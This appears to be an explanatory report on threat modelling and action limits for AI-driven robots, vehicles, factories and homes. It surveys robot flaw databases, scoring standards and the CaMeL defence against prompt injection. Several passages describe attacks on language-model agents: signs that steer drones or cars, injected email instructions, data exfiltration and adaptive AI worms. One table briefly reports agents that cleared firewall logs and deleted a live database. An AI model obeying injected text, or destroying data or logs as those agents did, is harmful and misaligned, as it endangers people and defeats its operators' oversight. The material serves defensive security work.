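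Attackers can reach many robots more simply through the cloud, because one weak check on a server can expose a whole fleet without any robot infecting another. A repair can be just as quick. Shark's owners did not have to install anything, while the Bluetooth flaw in the G1 remains on each robot until its software is updated. A company with limited time should therefore usually check its cloud permissions first, but it also needs a way to update robots that spend months offline.

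### The Robotic Hacking Community's database

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, made public its database of published flaws in robots, drones and related AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November.

| Records examined | Finding | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1,134 assessed records of all kinds | An attacker can use the flaw over a network or from nearby | 897 (79.1%) |
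| The same 1,134 | An attacker has to touch the hardware | 8 |
| 255 records specific to robots | An attacker can use the flaw over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 (65.5%) |
| The same 255 | Evidence confirms a fix | 127 (49.8%) |
| The same 255 | The group judges that serious physical effects are possible | 81 (31.8%) |

Another 229 of the 1,134 records fall into neither of the first two groups. Most presumably require an attacker who can already run software on the machine.

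By these counts, most published flaws do not require physical access, so locking a robot in a room at night offers limited protection if it stays connected. In the four cases above, the weak points were likewise wireless setup, the robot's own network and the cloud.

The database counts flaws rather than machines, so the 79.1 per cent figure does not mean that four out of five robots are open to remote attack. A flaw in a rare laboratory robot would add one record, as would a flaw in hundreds of thousands of vacuums. The figure also includes drones and AI software. The 65.5 per cent figure covers robots alone but applies a stricter test, so comparing the two does not show whether robots are safer than drones and AI software.

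The totals also depend on which flaws researchers choose to look for and report. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, which announced an earlier collection by the security company Alias Robotics, reports more than 280 flaws in the database and a count of 236 weaknesses in ROS 2. The company contributes to ROS 2 and had committed resources to tracking its flaws, so the ROS 2 count reflects where people looked. Similarly, the count of eight flaws that require touching the hardware may be low only because few researchers take robots apart to look for such flaws or report the ones they find.

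Fixes are confirmed for half of the robot records, compared with 90 per cent of those for AI software. Part of this gap could be a difference in openness. Much AI software is open source, so anyone can see a repair, whereas a robot manufacturer may change its firmware or servers without publishing details. Some of the other 128 robot flaws may therefore also have been fixed. Even so, a buyer who can't confirm that a manufacturer has fixed a flaw should assume that it is still there.

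The 81 records with possible physical effects are the most relevant to actuators and the least certain. The group stresses that the number comes from its own analysis and does not represent proven attacks. The group also has close ties to VicOne, a security company that helped build the database and benefits when robots look dangerous because it sells protection for them. VicOne (2026) calls the community "vendor-neutral", but the group's conference venue is described on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking events, as organised by VicOne's researchers. Because the database is open, outsiders can check the group's judgements against the published records.

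### An AI tool that looks for robot flaws

Manufacturers have often relied on the assumption that attacking a robot takes rare expertise. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cybersecurity AI* that AI has made it obsolete. In March 2026 they reported using CAI, an AI agent for security testing, on a robot lawnmower, a motorised exoskeleton that helps people walk, and a window-cleaning robot. CAI started with only each product's name. People guided it and intervened for safety when its tests reached the manufacturers' cloud systems.

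| Robot | Flaws | Most serious physical concern |
|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow lawnmower | 9 | Someone with one mower's login details could send commands to the 267 mowers connected |
| Hypershell X exoskeleton | 12 | Anyone within Bluetooth range could send motor commands while a person wears it |
| HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner | 17 | Someone nearby could switch off the suction that holds it to the glass |

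These were mostly basic failures, such as interfaces that required no login. The researchers tested motor commands on the window cleaner and say it could lose suction on a window, but they did not make this happen. The total of 38 includes some weaker findings. Two came from reading the exoskeleton's code and had no working attack, one was inferred from a chip's usual settings, and one appeared only once. Two more concerned privacy practices rather than ways into the robot.

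Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that finding these flaws with CAI took about seven hours and estimate that experts would have needed 33, which makes CAI a little under five times as fast. They also say the work would previously have taken months of specialised research, which implies a larger speedup than their estimates do. They acknowledge that the timings are not controlled measurements. An independent human team also tested the exoskeleton and got similar results in about five hours.

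The study does not show that a beginner could do the same, because its team included experienced robot hackers, among them Laflamme, who found the G1 flaws. A case reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* is better evidence about people without that background. Azdoufal, a software engineer, used an AI coding assistant to work out how to steer his new DJI vacuum with a games controller, and ended up with access to thousands of other people's machines. A threat model that lists only expert attackers would leave out an owner like him, who did not intend to attack anything.

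Even before these tools existed, attackers didn't need much skill. In 2017, the security company IOActive found nearly 50 flaws in more than a dozen robots, including network services without logins and updates that the robots did not check. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) notes that the three robots it studied had the same kinds of problem. The cheapest response is for manufacturers to run such a tool themselves before selling a robot, and they have little excuse not to if seven hours of testing can find this many basic mistakes.

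Reporting the flaws may not get them repaired. The researchers tried to contact all three manufacturers, and Hypershell replied that it was not accepting reports from outside researchers. The researchers also chose not to request CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for published flaws, because they think the CVE system does little to get flaws repaired. A buyer who searched CVE records for these products would therefore find none of the 38 flaws and might wrongly conclude that the robots were safe.

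The people who wrote the study have an interest in its conclusions. Most work for Alias Robotics, which makes CAI and a protective product called Robot Immune System, and the paper calls for new AI-based defences to succeed products of that kind. IOActive, which contributed to the study, sells security assessments. CAI is open source, so anyone can test the claim about speed. The most useful test would give CAI to people with no experience of robots.

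### Severity scores and physical harm

Companies often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10, to decide which flaws to repair first. The base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with its effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability. CVSS was designed for computers in general, so a flaw in a robot can get the same score as a flaw in an office printer.

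Two of the flaws above have the same score, even though they give an attacker different degrees of control. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* scores the G1 Bluetooth flaw at 7.7. That flaw gives an attacker full control of the computer that moves the humanoid. INCIBE gives the same score, based on exactly the same answers, to the Vision 60 flaw, which only lets an intruder join a session and partly interact with the robot.

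The exoskeleton and window cleaner provide a clearer example. The researchers who tested them assigned these scores, using version 3.1 of CVSS:

| Flaw | Score |
|---|---|
| Exoskeleton owners' email addresses and usage records are exposed | 9.9 |
| Anyone connected to the exoskeleton by Bluetooth can command its motors | 9.9 |
| The exoskeleton company's support mailbox is exposed | 9.7 |
| Anyone nearby can command the window cleaner's motors | 9.1 |

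A team that prioritised strictly by score would secure the mailbox before the machine that could fall from a window. Scores this close to the maximum also leave little room to rate a flaw higher because it could injure someone.

The Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS), which Alias Robotics presented and IOActive helped develop in 2018, is meant to correct this. IOActive says that CVSS misses a flaw's effects on safety, the robot's working environment and the consequences for other physical systems, all of which RVSS considers. IOActive's comparison does not score any flaw with both systems, so it does not show how much the ranking would change. Alias Robotics' own staff used CVSS for the three robots in 2026, which suggests that RVSS has not become the usual choice.

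CVSS has improved since RVSS appeared. Version 4.0 includes an optional field for recording that a flaw could injure people, but the field does not change the score. GCVE's *CVE-2025-41108* (2025), which covers an earlier flaw in the Vision 60, leaves it blank. Version 4.0 also lets customers raise a score for their own site if the flaw threatens safety there. Customers are better placed to make this adjustment because the manufacturer can't know whether a particular robot will patrol an empty yard or walk through a crowded station.

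## How does the threat model change between homes, vehicles, factories and public places?

The same machine can have a different threat model in different surroundings. The main differences are who can get near it, whether anyone can undo what it does, whether it can safely stop, how quickly a person can intervene, and how many other machines depend on the same online service. Engineers have separate methods for cars, industrial plants, robots and small electronic devices. These methods cover the five factors unevenly, and most were developed before language models controlled machines.

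### Five layers of capability

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, sorts machines by what they can do. Each layer in this table includes the abilities of the layers above it.

| Layer | Example | What an attacker can newly target |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | A door control that recognises faces | What the sensors pick up |
| Cognition | A museum guide robot that holds conversations | Reasoning and understanding of language |
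| Planning | A self-driving car | Routes, and predictions of how others will move |
| Action and interaction | A robot arm or humanoid | Control of movement and contact with people |
| Agentic system | A future robot with lasting memory and tools | Stored memories, tool calls and changes the robot makes to itself |

Li and colleagues sum up the pattern as "deeper capability entails broader risk". Weaknesses also carry over from one layer to the next. If a robot mistakes one object for another, it may reason badly about the scene, make an unsafe plan and carry it out.

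More capable machines almost by definition give attackers more ways in, since nobody can poison the memory of a machine that has none. But they don't necessarily do more harm. A lawnmower that recognises a child can stop, while one without cameras will run over whatever is in its path. The survey sorts published attacks and defences but does not compare accident rates between layers.

The scheme also leaves out where the machine works. A robot arm belongs to the same layer whether it stands behind a locked fence or hands drinks to customers in a café. The face-recognition door control is in the simplest layer, yet fooling it lets a burglar in. A team can use the layers to check that it hasn't forgotten a part of the machine, but it needs another method to account for the setting.

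### Vehicles: from impact and feasibility to a risk value

Car manufacturers use threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), following steps set out in the international standard ISO/SAE 21434. A team lists the car's assets, such as a signal or a piece of software, and describes the damage that interfering with them could cause. It rates the impact on road users in four categories: safety, money, vehicle operation and privacy. It then identifies the routes an attacker could take, rates how feasible they are, and combines impact and feasibility into a risk value.

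Manufacturers in the European Union, Japan and some other places must assess the cyber security risks of a new type of car to get it approved under UN Regulation No. 155. The regulation lists examples of threats and countermeasures but doesn't prescribe a method for assessing the risks.

Annex H of the standard uses a car's headlamps as an example. In one scenario, an attacker gets into the navigation unit through its mobile phone connection, and the unit then sends a false signal that switches off the lamps. The car is travelling at night and hits a tree. The impact on safety is "severe", the highest of four ratings.

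One way to rate feasibility uses five factors, which UL, a testing company, lists as elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, equipment and window of opportunity. The standard's annexes suggest points for each factor, and harder attacks get more points. Suppose a team judges the headlamp attack as follows.

| Factor | Judgement | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a week | 1 |
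| Expertise | Several experts in different fields | 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Confidential information | 7 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited, because the attack is remote | 0 |

The total is 20, which falls in the "low" feasibility band of 20 to 24. A total of 14 to 19 would be medium, and anything less would be high. The team then looks up the risk value in a matrix. The annex gives this one as an example:

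| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | **3** | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The risk value is 3 out of 5. The software company itemis points out that feasibility doesn't affect the risk value when the damage would be negligible, so the team doesn't need to rate the feasibility of those attacks.

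The risk value depends heavily on assumptions about the attacker. If an AI tool let one proficient person do the work of several experts, the expertise points would drop from 8 to 3. That would lower the total to 15, make feasibility medium and raise the risk value to 4, even though the car had not changed. Teams that rated expertise before such tools existed need to rate it again. Many ratings could change at once, since AI helped find dozens of flaws in three commercial robots within hours.

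The risk value depends just as much on the choice of rating approach. The annexes also describe a simpler approach that considers only how close the attacker has to be and rates any attack over a mobile network as highly feasible. Under it, the same headlamp attack gets a 5. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) points out that the standard prescribes what to do but not how, and doesn't define exactly what the ratings mean. Companies have had to work out these details themselves, and Taiwan's vehicle manufacturers' association, TTVMA, has published a practical guide to this one chapter of the standard. Two companies' risk values are therefore comparable only if both explain how they got them.

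### Factories and utilities: zones, conduits and attackers' methods

A car manufacturer analyses a product before selling it, but a factory's owner has to protect a site full of equipment from many suppliers, some of it decades old. Under IEC 62443, the main family of standards for this, the owner divides the site into zones (groups of equipment with the same security needs) and conduits (groups of connections between zones). The owner estimates the worst consequences of an attack on the site before dividing it, and afterwards examines the zones and conduits whose risk is too high to accept.

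Each zone and conduit gets a target security level. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations. Level 2 protects against deliberate attackers with simple means, level 3 against those with sophisticated means and specialist skills, and level 4 against those who also have extensive resources. The standard calls for separating office computers from control equipment, and recommends separate zones for safety systems, wireless devices and anything that connects only temporarily, such as a contractor's laptop.

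Office security rules can be dangerous in a plant. An office computer may lock an account after several wrong passwords, but IEC 62443 prohibits even brief lockouts on accounts that operators need for essential functions. Otherwise an attacker could lock an operator out of the controls by typing wrong passwords.

A language-model agent is hard to place in this scheme. If it reads suppliers' emails in the office zone and changes machine settings in the control zone, its connections form a conduit between the two. A firewall on that conduit can check that a command has the right format and comes from the agent's account, but a hijacked agent's commands would pass both checks. It makes sense to put such an agent in the least trusted zone from which it takes text, and to treat every setting it sends as coming from that zone.

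Zones show where an attacker might cross, and a catalogue of past attacks helps anticipate what the attacker might do next. MITRE (2020) extended ATT&CK, its catalogue of ordinary cyber attacks, to industrial control systems (ICS), which run refineries, power grids and wastewater plants. WaterISAC's *MITRE Releases ATT&CK for ICS as Common Lexicon* explains that the industrial version starts from goals that attackers don't have in an office, such as disrupting a physical process, destroying property or injuring people.

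Two of the catalogue's 12 tactics, "impair process control" and "inhibit response function", are specific to industrial equipment. An attacker who changes a controller's logic so that a tank overfills is impairing process control, and one who also suppresses the high-level alarm is inhibiting the response. The combination is worse than either alone because the alarm is there to warn of an overfill. CISA's *Inhibit Response Function (TA0107)*, a page based on the catalogue, notes that some effects show at once and others do slower, longer-lasting damage.

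The October 2026 edition of MITRE ATT&CK lists 78 techniques and 26 sub-techniques for industrial systems, along with 53 countermeasures and 10 campaigns (series of related real attacks), including newly added ones against American water utilities. An owner can use the techniques to test a zone diagram by asking which conduit an attacker would have to cross to carry out each one. But ATT&CK covers only what attackers do, so an owner also needs a method such as STPA-Sec to find commands that are dangerous without an attack.

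### Where AI belongs in a plant

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published voluntary advice for owners who want to add AI to operational technology. The advice, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), covers language models and agents as well as older kinds of machine learning.

The agencies use the Purdue model, which arranges a plant's equipment in levels. Sensors and actuators are at level 0, the controllers that run them at level 1, the systems that supervise one process at level 2, and those that supervise the whole site at level 3. Business computers are at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models, which might detect that a pump is wearing out, are typically at levels 0 to 3. Language models are typically at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

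The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because the models can make things up and may not be reliable enough. For other uses, they advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. They also prefer that the plant send data out to the AI system, so that the system has no permanent connection into the plant.

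This advice also applies outside factories, because the agencies' definition of operational technology includes building management systems and physical access controls. It therefore covers the heating and the side door of the imaginary office building. Deciding whether to unlock a door during a fire is a safety decision, and on the agencies' advice the language model shouldn't make it, even though the building's manager probably thinks of the assistant as office software.

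Several of the risks the agencies list can arise without an attacker. A model may become less accurate as the plant's processes change. False alarms can distract operators or cause needless shutdowns. Operators who rely on the AI system may also gradually forget how to run the equipment by hand, making manual control a less reliable fallback. The agencies recommend training staff to check the system's output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage readings or their own senses.

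They illustrate their advice with a fictional plan to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The plan's goals include cutting downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent, and false alarms must be rare. It names only one risk, that staff might replace equipment too early. It omits the more dangerous error, in which the system predicts no failure, staff postpone an inspection and the generator breaks down. A team using the example as a template should add that case.

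The agencies also tell owners to set thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control, and to make sure their safety and incident response procedures include ways to bypass or replace the AI system. They recommend logging the AI system under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines. After an accident, an investigator could at least tell whether a setting came from the agent or from the engineer whose account it might otherwise have used.

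### Robots that work near people

A robot arm in a plant can fit into the plant's zones, but a robot that moves among people needs its own analysis. *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* (Moulard, Hortala and colleagues, 2019) is one such analysis, for robots built on the widely used ROS 2 software. It is a draft, last changed in January 2021.

The threat model first lists the people and systems that interact with the robot, and whether each is within the robot's reach. A user or another robot may be nearby, while a remote operator or a cloud service is not. The threat model then lists assets, including physical safety, and entry points, including sensors. The University of York's guidance on cobots, robots designed to work beside people, also treats physical safety as part of integrity, along with protecting the robot's behaviour from tampering.

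A small malicious component can endanger someone. In one example, a robot follows a person, moving faster the further away the person seems to be. The tracking component, which comes from an outside supplier, falsely reports that the person is far away, and the robot suddenly accelerates into them. The motors receive a properly formed command from the usual source. The proposed remedies are to isolate outside components and to have every component check the messages it receives.

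Moulard and colleagues sort threats with STRIDE, then score them with DREAD, an older Microsoft scheme. DREAD gives each threat 1 to 3 points each for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, for a maximum of 15.

| Threat | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A user accidentally sets the robot up wrongly | 3 | 15 |
| An attacker reads the robot's settings | 1 | 13 |
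| An attacker alters commands to the motors | 3 | 12 |
| An attacker provokes an emergency stop | 2 | 11 |
| An attacker takes over the long-range connection | 3 | 10 |

The first row usefully shows that an honest mistake can rank as high as any attack. But reading the settings gets a higher total than altering the motor commands, because damage counts for only a fifth of the score. CVSS has a similar weakness. A team that uses these scores should look at the damage column before the total.

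Moulard and colleagues apply the general list to TurtleBot 3, a small educational robot, and MARA, an industrial arm. For the TurtleBot, they record which threats remain after the owner switches on ROS 2's encryption and identity checks. Strangers can no longer send movement commands, but someone who steals a component's key still can, and a component with permission to send messages can still flood another with them. The software also can't help if someone jams the Wi-Fi, because the TurtleBot has no second connection.

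Alias Robotics' *Case Studies* describes the arm picking up and placing objects in a plant where robots and trained staff work together. Neither robot has to deal with the general public, and the list of people who interact with a robot includes users, developers and remote operators, but no passers-by. A team with a delivery robot on a pavement would have to add passers-by, because the robot could hurt them and they could put something in front of its camera.

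### Devices in the home

A home has no security staff and no zone diagram, so much of its security depends on what manufacturers build into each device. MITRE's EMB3D is a threat model for embedded devices, which are small computers built into other products. MITRE (2023) announced it with the security companies Red Balloon Security and Narf. It covers internet-connected household devices as well as sectors such as water, cars, medicine and unmanned aircraft.

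The analyst lists a device's properties, such as its hardware, its network connections and how it receives software updates. MITRE links each property to the threats it makes possible, and each threat to countermeasures. The analyst then checks whether the device is vulnerable to each threat. For a robot vacuum that downloads its own updates, for example, the analyst should check whether the vacuum verifies that they are genuine. The seven ECOVACS models and series that accepted malicious updates would have failed that check.

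This method suits manufacturers because they know a device's properties long before they know its buyers. Owners can also use it to decide what to ask for before they buy. MITRE's *EMB3D Background* says the catalogue draws on attacks seen in the field, demonstrations and theory, so a listed threat may never have been used in a real attack.

EMB3D lists threats by device, so a vacuum gets the same list in an empty flat as in a hospital ward where someone could trip over it. It also covers one device at a time, but some of the worst outcomes in a home come from combinations. In the smart-home experiment on Gemini, the lights and the boiler worked correctly, and the problem was the assistant allowed to operate them. The researchers rated the risks with an adapted version of the car standard, which suggests they found no household method that suited them better.

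### Five questions about the setting

ATT&CK for ICS and EMB3D are catalogues, so they leave most questions about the setting to their users. The other four methods deal with those questions in different ways.

| Question | ISO/SAE 21434 (cars) | IEC 62443 (plants) | ROS 2 threat model (robots) | Guidance on AI in plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get near? | Part of the feasibility rating | Location and access help to define zones | Marks people and systems as nearby or remote | Leaves this to the site's existing security |
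| Can anyone undo the action? | Part of the impact rating | Part of the estimated consequences | Advises making changes to settings reversible | Advises keeping a known good state to restore |
| Is stopping safe? | Depends on the damage scenario | Protects essential functions from security measures | Treats the emergency stop as a target | Advises falling back on ordinary automation or manual control |
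| How fast can a person intervene? | No separate rating | No separate rating | No separate rating | Warns that problems can escalate before operators notice |
| How many machines share a service? | Usually rates one vehicle at a time | Treats outside connections as conduits | Lists cloud services among those that command the robot | Advises asking suppliers whether AI can run without their cloud |

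Who can get near the machine depends on the setting. A factory can check people at the gate, so the most likely nearby attackers are staff and contractors. In a home, they are household members, guests and neighbours within wireless range. In a public place, anyone may approach. The printed patch that stopped a robot arm from doing its tasks would be easier to stick on a lamp post than to smuggle into a locked plant. The car standard's "window of opportunity" rating reflects these differences well, as long as the team reassesses it when the machine moves.

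The threat model depends partly on **whether anyone can undo the action**. Moulard and colleagues recommend reversible changes to settings, and the agencies recommend backups. These measures can restore software, but not a batch of spoiled medicine or an injured hand, and restoring a setting may come too late to prevent damage. A team therefore needs to ask separately whether it can reverse the command and whether it can reverse the effect. In a home, turning the heating back on reverses the command that turned it off, but doesn't repair a pipe that froze and burst in the meantime.

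Whether stopping is safe depends on the system and what it is doing. A robot arm can often halt where it is, unless it is pressing against someone or holding something heavy above them. A car that halts in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new danger. A chemical process may need cooling for hours after the main reaction has stopped, so the agencies advise falling back on conventional automation or manual control instead of simply cutting off the AI system.

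A drone in flight can't simply stop, because it has to land somewhere. *CHAI* (2025) studies an emergency in which a drone has to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. An attacker has put up a sign on the crowded roof, and the model that interprets the drone's camera images may treat the sign as a reason to land there. The attack requires the model to choose the landing place from those images. One fix is to choose safe landing places before take-off and store them where camera input can't change them.

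An attacker can also aim to trigger a robot's emergency stop. Moulard and colleagues describe an attacker who does this by sending impossible movement commands, and they mark it as a threat to physical safety as well as to the robot's work. They recommend discarding and reporting such commands where that is safe, and using commands that remain safe if the connection fails. If the connection fails, a robot told to keep a certain speed may keep going, whereas one told to go to a certain point will stop when it gets there.

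**How fast a person can intervene.** Human supervision works only if

time to notice + time to decide + time for the machine to respond < time until harm

The fictional generator plan allows 30 days for this, so a person can review every recommendation. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 21 metres in the 1.5 seconds a driver might take to start braking. A remote supervisor watching several cars would probably need longer. Supervision that is adequate for one action channel can therefore be useless for another on the same site.

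None of the three older methods in the table rates this separately. ISO 26262, a separate standard on accidental faults in cars, does rate "controllability", which is how likely it is that the driver or others involved can avoid the harm. A driverless car has no driver to do so. Many published methods for analysing threats to cars were designed for conventional vehicles and also do not account for this loss of human control.

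When attackers target a service that many machines share, the size of the fleet matters as much as the design of the machine. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) reports that attackers are likely to target the logins, cloud services and update channels behind robots, vehicles and industrial systems. In the matrix above, a severe and highly feasible attack gets a risk value of 5 whether it affects one car or 100,000. EVITA, an older European method for cars, has higher severity classes for attacks that injure people in several vehicles. Teams that use the newer standard can record the number of affected vehicles next to the risk value.

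The effects of a shared failure also depend on the setting. If a cloud service failure stops every robot vacuum in a city, floors go uncleaned, but if it stops every driverless taxi, the cars may block traffic, including ambulances. Analysing a single taxi would miss this risk, because a safe stop would count as a success.

### Have the methods caught up with language models?

Only the agencies' guidance was written with language models and agents in mind. ISO/SAE 21434 dates from 2021, and the ROS 2 threat model last changed that year. The guidance contains advice and a fictional example but no tests. The agencies say that international technical standards for AI mostly address office-type computing, not industrial equipment.

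MITRE updates its catalogues more often, but not yet in this respect. The October 2026 edition of ATT&CK added techniques that target or use AI, but MITRE lists them under the version for ordinary business computers. The new industrial techniques concern how attackers run commands and communicate with equipment they have compromised. According to MITRE, the previous main edition, in April, added sub-techniques to the industrial version. These made it more detailed but did not add AI. EMB3D's release notes list two new threats in April 2025 and none since. The June 2026 release only added a way to share its mapping tool's results as a link.

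A plant that uses a language model can combine ATT&CK for ICS with ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and the agencies advise security teams to add ATLAS when they model threats. ATLAS covers how an attacker might hijack a model, and ATT&CK for ICS covers what an attacker does to a controller. The team has to connect the two itself, because the danger is that an attacker hijacks the model and then uses it to reach the controller.

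Researchers have tested attacks on machines steered by language models more than they have tested threat-modelling methods on those machines. *CHAI* tests attacks on driving and object-tracking models as well as the landing drone. In one scenario, a malicious sign makes a driving model choose to accelerate towards a pedestrian crossing. The researchers also tested printed signs against small robotic vehicles. These results show that text in the scene belongs in a vehicle's threat model, but not whether a team following ISO/SAE 21434 would have included it. The smart-home study comes closest to testing the method, but the researchers already knew which attacks worked when they rated the risks, so it doesn't show that the method would have found them.

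Another recent concern is worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory-built worm that uses a language model to adapt its attack to each machine it reaches. It spread through a test network of servers, workstations and internet-connected devices. The worm ran the model on the machines it infected, so no AI company could have stopped it by closing an account.

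Ordinary worms usually depend on one or a few flaws that many machines share, so the mixture of equipment typical of a factory has given some protection against them. An adaptive worm weakens that protection because it doesn't need every machine to have the same flaw. In the earlier formula for robots, R = n × p, it could raise n, the number of vulnerable machines within reach.

Anthropic researchers also warned in October 2026 that small AI models could copy themselves onto products such as smart televisions and household appliances, according to CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* (2026). Later that month, Tom's Guide's *A cyber compromise could potentially translate into unsafe physical behavior* presented a security expert's view of how such self-copying AI models could threaten cars and drones.

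The evidence for cars and drones is much weaker than for computer networks. Guan and colleagues' test network included neither. A worm that reached a car's entertainment system would still have to get through to the brakes or steering, which manufacturers usually put behind a gateway that filters messages. It would also need somewhere to run its model. A modern car might have enough computing power, but a small drone probably wouldn't, so the worm would need a connection to a larger machine. Owners can check these conditions for their own fleets before anyone demonstrates an attack.

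The response to an infection would also depend on the setting. The owner of an infected television can unplug it. A factory may need to keep an infected controller running until the process it controls is safe to shut down, and the operator of a drone fleet has to land the drones before anyone can remove the infection.

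## Which limits on an agent's actions follow from a threat model, and how well do they work?

A threat model should lead to limits on what an agent can reach, where it can send data, how hard and fast it can move a machine, and which actions need a person's approval. Limits enforced by ordinary code have stopped nearly every attack in published tests, but the strictest have also kept agents from finishing much of their normal work. Fewer tests have examined limits on robots.

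### From threats to limits

Most of the failures described so far suggest a particular limit.

| What went wrong | Limit | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| An update agent cleared the firewall's logs | No write access to logs | The operating system |
| Replit's agent deleted a live database | Passwords for the development copy only | The database |
| An assistant could send private data to an attacker's site | Outgoing connections to approved addresses only | The network |
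| A false touch reading made a robot arm crush a box | A cap on the gripper's force | The motor's controller |
| An assistant could follow instructions in a stranger's email | A filter that looks for injected instructions | A model's judgement |

The filter differs from the other limits because an attacker may be able to write text that gets it to allow a harmful action. An operating system that denies access to a file does so regardless of what the agent has read. The Frontier Model Forum calls such limits deterministic, and calls filters and other trained detectors probabilistic. It recommends using both, since deterministic limits alone may make an agent too restricted to be useful.

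### Least privilege in practice

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two examples of excessive access: a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, not just the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They advise limiting access to the exact resources, operations and times a task needs. Credentials should expire when the job ends, and agents should not be able to change their own privileges.

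The timing of permission checks also matters. In the customer support scenario, the attacker exploited permission decisions made at start-up, so the agencies want a central service to check every request. In the imaginary office building, the lock's controller would check each time whether the assistant may open that door at that hour.

Expiring permissions suit one-off jobs better than recurring ones. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an agent that updates a calendar from the user's inbox every day. Either somebody renews its access each morning, or the access becomes permanent in practice.

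A sandbox limits which files and programs an agent can reach, and network rules limit where it can send data. Some developers offer a "logged out" mode, in which the agent works without the user's passwords. But none of these limits prevents misuse of a permitted channel. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that if a sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still send private data by email. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's list of approved sites in much the same way.

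### Separating reading, planning and acting

The six agencies recommend dividing the work among roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them. They don't define the roles, but presumably the Reader handles outside text and can't act, the Orchestrator plans, and the Actuator (here software, not a motor) carries out the plan.

Simon Willison proposed a version with two language models in 2023. A privileged model plans and calls tools, while a quarantined model with no tools processes outside text. The privileged model never receives that text or a summary of it, but it can still output an instruction such as "show the user summary 1".

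Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design, and Willison (2025) uses their example to explain it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can replace the address, so the assistant sends the document to the wrong person even though the attacker can't change its plan.

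CaMeL, which the DeepMind researchers published in 2025, closes this gap by tracking where each piece of data came from. It works as follows.

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It has not yet received any outside text.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from outside text, such as Bob's address, the quarantined model extracts it in a fixed format.
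4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. A value worked out from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. It might send an email only if the recipient's address is trusted, and otherwise ask the user.

Suppose the building's manager asks the assistant to unlock the side door at the time given in a courier's email. The courier can influence the time but can't make the assistant unlock the door twice or unlock a different one. A policy could also forbid unlocking the door at night.

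CaMeL gives much less protection when the user asks the agent to do whatever a document says. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was of this kind, and that CaMeL's designers considered it outside their threat model. The building's assistant has almost exactly this job, since its goal is to deal with tenants' emails. The manager would have to replace that goal with a list of things the assistant may do for a tenant.

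### How well CaMeL works

CaMeL's security results are consistently strong. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL on 15 openly available models, most of them small, and 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded.

CaMeL's task-completion results are worse and vary more. Tallam and Miller report that it completed 67 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, in its original evaluation. In the *SecureClaw* test, it completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The models tested by Xu and colleagues completed an average of 24.9 per cent of tasks with CaMeL and 59.4 per cent without it. With eight of the 15 models, CaMeL failed to get a working program in more than 15 per cent of runs.

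Some of the protection is a side effect of these failures. In *MetaPermit* (2026), CaMeL's program often retrieved the information it needed but stopped before finishing the user's task, which also made the attack fail. An agent that does nothing would have a perfect security score, so a team should count how often the agent both resists the attack and finishes the task.

Garby and colleagues measured the effect of the policy checks in step 5 by running AgentDojo's banking tasks using two models, with and without the checks.

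| Model | Policy checks | Successful attacks, in completed runs | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 1 of 240 | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 0 of 231 | 37.5% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 4 of 382 | 70.8% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 0 of 357 | 37.5% |

Planning before reading any outside text provided nearly all of the measured protection. The checks stopped a handful of attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. These results probably understate the checks' value, because in two-thirds of the benchmark's combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool that the plan would never use. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would target the addresses and amounts, which the checks help protect.

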